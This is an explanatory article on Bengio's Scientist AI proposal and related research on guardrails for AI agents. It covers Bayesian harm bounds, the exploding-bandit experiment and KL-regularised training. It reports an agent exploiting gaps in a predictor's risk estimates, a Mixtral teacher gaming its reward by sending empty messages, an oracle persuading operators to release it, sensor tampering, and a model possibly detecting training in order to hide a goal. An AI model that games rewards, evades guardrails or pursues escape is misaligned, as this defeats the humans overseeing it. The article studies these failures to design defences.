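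Scientist AI also treats text differently from a language model. If the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" appears in the data, Scientist AI records only that somebody wrote it. It treats the truth of the sentence as a separate, hidden variable, which may or may not help explain why the person wrote it. Users can then ask whether a claim is true instead of what a person would say about it.

Given the data and the prior, every question has one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer because of the effects it would have. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the system closer to this ideal, but to make agents more dangerous. Real training never reaches the ideal, however, so a hidden goal could still show up in the system's errors.

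Researchers could use Scientist AI to suggest hypotheses and design experiments. It could also act as a guardrail for other AIs. In an example from *AI Safety*, an agent proposes installing a software patch, and the predictor forecasts the consequences. If the probability of harm is above a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues plan to build a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing model. In the long term, they want to train the system from scratch so that it doesn't inherit a tendency to imitate people.

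### Bounding the probability of harm

Averaging over theories can understate the probability of harm. If an action has a 50% chance of causing harm under the true theory, but that theory has only a tenth of the weight and the action is safe under all the others, the average is 5%. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an upper bound on the probability of harm under the true theory, without knowing which theory that is.

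They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right. Acting on the most pessimistic member's estimate would always be safe, but some members are much less plausible than others. Each theory's posterior, its probability given the data, shows how seriously to take it.

Their first theorem applies when the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution. For each theory, multiply its posterior by the probability of harm it predicts, and pick the theory with the highest product:

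| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.020 |

Here the guardrail uses theory B's estimate, 0.10. With enough data, the true theory almost certainly ends up with the highest posterior and stays there. From then on the bound holds, because the chosen theory's product of posterior and probability of harm is at least as high as the true theory's, and its posterior is no higher, so its probability of harm can't be lower. If A is true, 0.10 is a safe overestimate of 0.02. But if C is true and doesn't yet have the highest posterior, 0.10 is too low. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

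An agent's observations usually aren't independent, because they depend on what it has done. A drone that avoids a district learns little about it, so the true theory may never become the most probable. For this case, Bengio and colleagues prove a weaker result, that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the posterior of the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. The proof uses the inverse of this posterior, which is positive and doesn't grow on average, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value.

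The guardrail can therefore ignore theories whose posterior has fallen far enough. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one that has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and all those above it. Call the set it keeps $I^\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every time $t$,

$$P(H=1 \mid x, \tau^*, Z_{1:t}) \le \max_{i \in I^\alpha} P(H=1 \mid x, \tau_i, Z_{1:t}).$$

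Here $H=1$ means harm occurs, $x$ is the situation and proposed action, $\tau^*$ is the true theory and $Z_{1:t}$ is the data so far. In the table, $\alpha = 0.15$ keeps A and B and gives a bound of 0.10, while $\alpha = 0.05$ keeps all three and gives a bound of 0.20.

#### The exploding bandit

The researchers tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has some of ten possible features, and its average payout is the number of its features that also appear on a hidden list. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely. The machine explodes and ends the game if any payout exceeds a threshold close to the best arm's average, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 rounds for each setting.

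With $\alpha$ close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and the agent often died. With $\alpha$ close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent survived but earned little. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the lists. The guardrail from the first theorem was also very cautious, although its assumption of independent data was false here.

These results show how much the guarantee limits what the agent can do. With 1,024 equally probable lists, we can be 95% sure of the bound only if $\alpha$ is below about 1 in 20,000, so any list with that much posterior probability can block an arm. At higher values the agent gets more done, but the theorem gives a weaker guarantee, and once $\alpha$ reaches 1 in 1,024 it gives none. With large values of $\alpha$, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of arms that had a 50% chance of exploding.

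Even a guardrail with the true list let many agents die when it allowed any action with up to a 10% chance of harm. A 10% risk in each of 25 rounds leads to an explosion 93% of the time, so a limit on each action cannot replace a limit on the whole series.

#### If the true theory has no weight

All these bounds rely on the realizability assumption that the true theory has a positive prior. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong without it. Suppose a coin is fair, but the system considers only two theories, that it lands heads 70% of the time or that it does so 30% of the time. Whenever heads is ten flips ahead, the system gives odds of about 4,800 to 1 for the first theory, and when tails is ten ahead, it gives the same odds for the second. After 100 flips, there is more than a one-in-three chance that one side leads by at least ten. The system will forever keep switching between near-certainty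 in one wrong theory and near-certainty in the other.

A related problem is sensor tampering. Under one theory, the data might record harm whenever it occurs, and under another, whatever the sensor reports. Both theories make the same predictions until someone interferes with the sensor, so no amount of earlier data can distinguish them. A small enough $\alpha$ is likely to keep both in the set, and if tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the data would favour the wrong theory.

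### Staying close to a predictor

Among the open problems, Bengio and colleagues ask how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimates. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show how serious this problem can be, and Bengio is one of them. They study a common way of restraining language models. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further for reward while penalising it for moving too far from the base model. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a single choice between actions $a$ is

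$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the new policy and $\beta$ is the base policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the base policy never takes some action, a new policy that sometimes takes it is infinitely far from it, so any finite limit on the distance forbids the action. This makes the method attractive for safety, provided the base policy is the trusted one.

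In practice, the base policy is only a prediction of what trusted people would do. Suppose a pilot would never land on a highway. A predictor trained on his flights can't be sure of that in an unfamiliar district, so it gives a landing there a probability of 1 in 1,000. A drone that always lands on the highway is infinitely far from the pilot but only 6.9 nats from the predictor, so a limit of 10 nats allows it.

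The predictor isn't making a mistake here, because a careful Bayesian has to leave a small probability for behaviour it can't rule out. The agent can then make that behaviour certain.

#### Why more data barely helps

Cohen and colleagues prove this for an ideal predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and favours those with short programs. For each hypothesis about the pilot, there is another that agrees with it until some new event $E$ happens, perhaps the first snowfall, and after that maximises the agent's reward. Past flights can't count against the second hypothesis, because $E$ has never happened. Its only disadvantage is a longer program, and the extra length is at most

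$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\xi) + d \ \text{ bits}.$$

$K$ is Kolmogorov complexity and $U$ is the agent's utility function. The product $v\xi$ combines the utility $v$ that the agent aims for with the probability $\xi$ that the predictor gave to the history so far. The constant $d$ covers a few standard routines. The predictor therefore gives these reward-maximising hypotheses at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of its weight, and an agent that waits for $E$ and then switches incurs a one-time penalty of about $\Delta$ bits, however long it continues afterwards.

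If $\Delta$ is 100 bits, the switch requires about 69 nats. A seemingly strict allowance that averages 0.01 nats per token reaches that total after about 7,000 tokens.

More training data helps only by covering more of the simple events, so that the simplest event not yet seen takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

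#### A teacher who stops talking

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, in which one copy played a student and another a teacher. They trained the teacher with a reward that depended on how positive the student's replies were, and limited the teacher's total KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. An empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5 out of 1.

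With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student then replied with empty messages. The teacher used much of its limit on the first few, after which continuing the pattern used very little. With 10 nats, it did this less consistently. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, rated the original model above the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of comparisons and above the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%. When the conversations were made longer without raising the limit, empty messages were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

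A limit of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that the base model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers go silent like this even that often, so the trained teacher probably differed more from real teachers than from the base model's imitation of them.

The experiment shows that an agent can steer a good predictor into simple behaviour that the people the predictor models would hardly ever choose. This supports only part of the theory. Silence is a simple policy, but not because it maximises reward, so the experiment didn't test whether near-optimal policies in general are simple. Mixtral also isn't an ideal Bayesian predictor, and a teacher being rude is far less serious than a catastrophe.

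#### Asking when the hypotheses disagree

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base policy, which uses the same kind of set as the harm bound. It gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set assigns to it:

| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land in the yard | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Go home | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
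| Land on the highway | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.8, so the system asks a human for help the remaining 20% of the time. If the correct hypothesis is in the set, the cautious policy never gives an action a higher probability than the pilot would. A KL limit measured from the cautious policy is then at least as strict as one measured from the pilot. Requests for help become rarer over time, but nobody yet knows how to compute such a policy for a large model.

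For Scientist AI, this means that an averaged probability is a sensible answer to a question that comes up by chance, but is much less trustworthy when an agent has searched thousands of actions for one that looks safe by that average.

### Can a predictor stay free of goals?

In the work by Cohen and colleagues, the agent has the goal, and the predictor only fails to restrain it. An older worry is that a predictor could itself become an agent. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that even a perfectly confined system affects the world through its answers, and might persuade its operators to release it. The paper therefore assumes, pessimistically, that the system gets its highest reward for escaping. One of its two safe designs limits the system to a short list of answers that people already believe to be harmless.

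That assumption puts the goal in at the start, but a goal might also arise from prediction itself. A system that maximised its long-term accuracy could benefit from making the world more predictable. Some forecasts also make themselves true. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if people expect it to survive, and a 90% chance if a forecast leads them to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 5% and 90% are then both accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system should give.

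*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives LawZero's formal reply. Its central requirement is that training be "consequence-invariant", meaning that the predictor learns from a fixed dataset and nothing in training rewards it for what happens after someone uses its answers. Developers also may not choose between two versions by checking whose forecasts came true after release, because that would favour a version that made its own forecasts come true. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its answers. In cases like the bank, separate code chooses between the accurate forecasts by a rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the one with less risk of harm.

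The mathematical version of the requirement uses symmetry. Suppose a token on a number line moves right with whatever probability the predictor announces, between 1/4 and 3/4, and otherwise moves left. Every announcement in that range is accurate, so the predictor could steer the token. If left and right are interchangeable under the prior, a consequence-invariant predictor that announces 0.7 at −2 must announce 0.3 at 2. It therefore can't steer the token to 5, which would require announcing more than 0.5 at both places. Symmetry rules out only goals that change when left and right are swapped, so the predictor can still steer the token to 0.

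#### Hidden goals by accident

Even if training never rewards a goal, it might produce one by chance. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, after the guardrail has checked them, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount. This is an outcome-based test, although it uses the ideal posterior's probabilities instead of actual frequencies. They prove that at every step of training

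$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If the share is one in a billion and training can multiply it by at most 1,000, the probability that a trained predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million.

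The proof is short, but the hard part is showing that the two numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm needs many coordinated errors, which random predictors almost never make. Like Yudkowsky, they treat an outcome that would be very unlikely by chance as a sign that something was aiming for it. In their example, serious harm requires a mental health chatbot's guardrail to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is $10^{-20{,}000}$.

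Bengio and colleagues don't claim that the errors are independent, and in a neural network they probably wouldn't be. One false belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could cause all 10,000 errors. The share of dangerous predictors might then be closer to 1% than to $10^{-20{,}000}$, even if none of them had a goal. Bengio and colleagues concede in an appendix that the rarity argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that the training score barely penalises. Nobody can calculate either number directly, and tests could show that a proposed value is too small but could not confirm it.

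A stronger argument is that training gives a predictor no reason to acquire goals. The theorems about world models show that an agent needs knowledge to succeed at many tasks, but not that knowledge requires goals. If a goal arose by accident, training would not reward the predictor for pursuing it. The goal could still persist if it did little damage to accuracy, and some of a network's internal beliefs might never appear in its explanations.

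LawZero has not yet shown that anyone can train such a predictor at scale. The 2026 paper sets requirements for sorting text into claims and facts but gives no finished method. In experiments, LawZero researchers found that existing language models could recognise dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. They discuss whether a model could use dropout as a sign that it is in training, which would make a hidden goal harder to detect.

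LawZero also limits its safety case to the predictor's own hidden goals. The case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor, though LawZero is now researching such agents. A user could build one without much difficulty by repeatedly asking the predictor what someone with a certain goal would do next, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested using another copy of Scientist AI to check for this, and said that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it guards.
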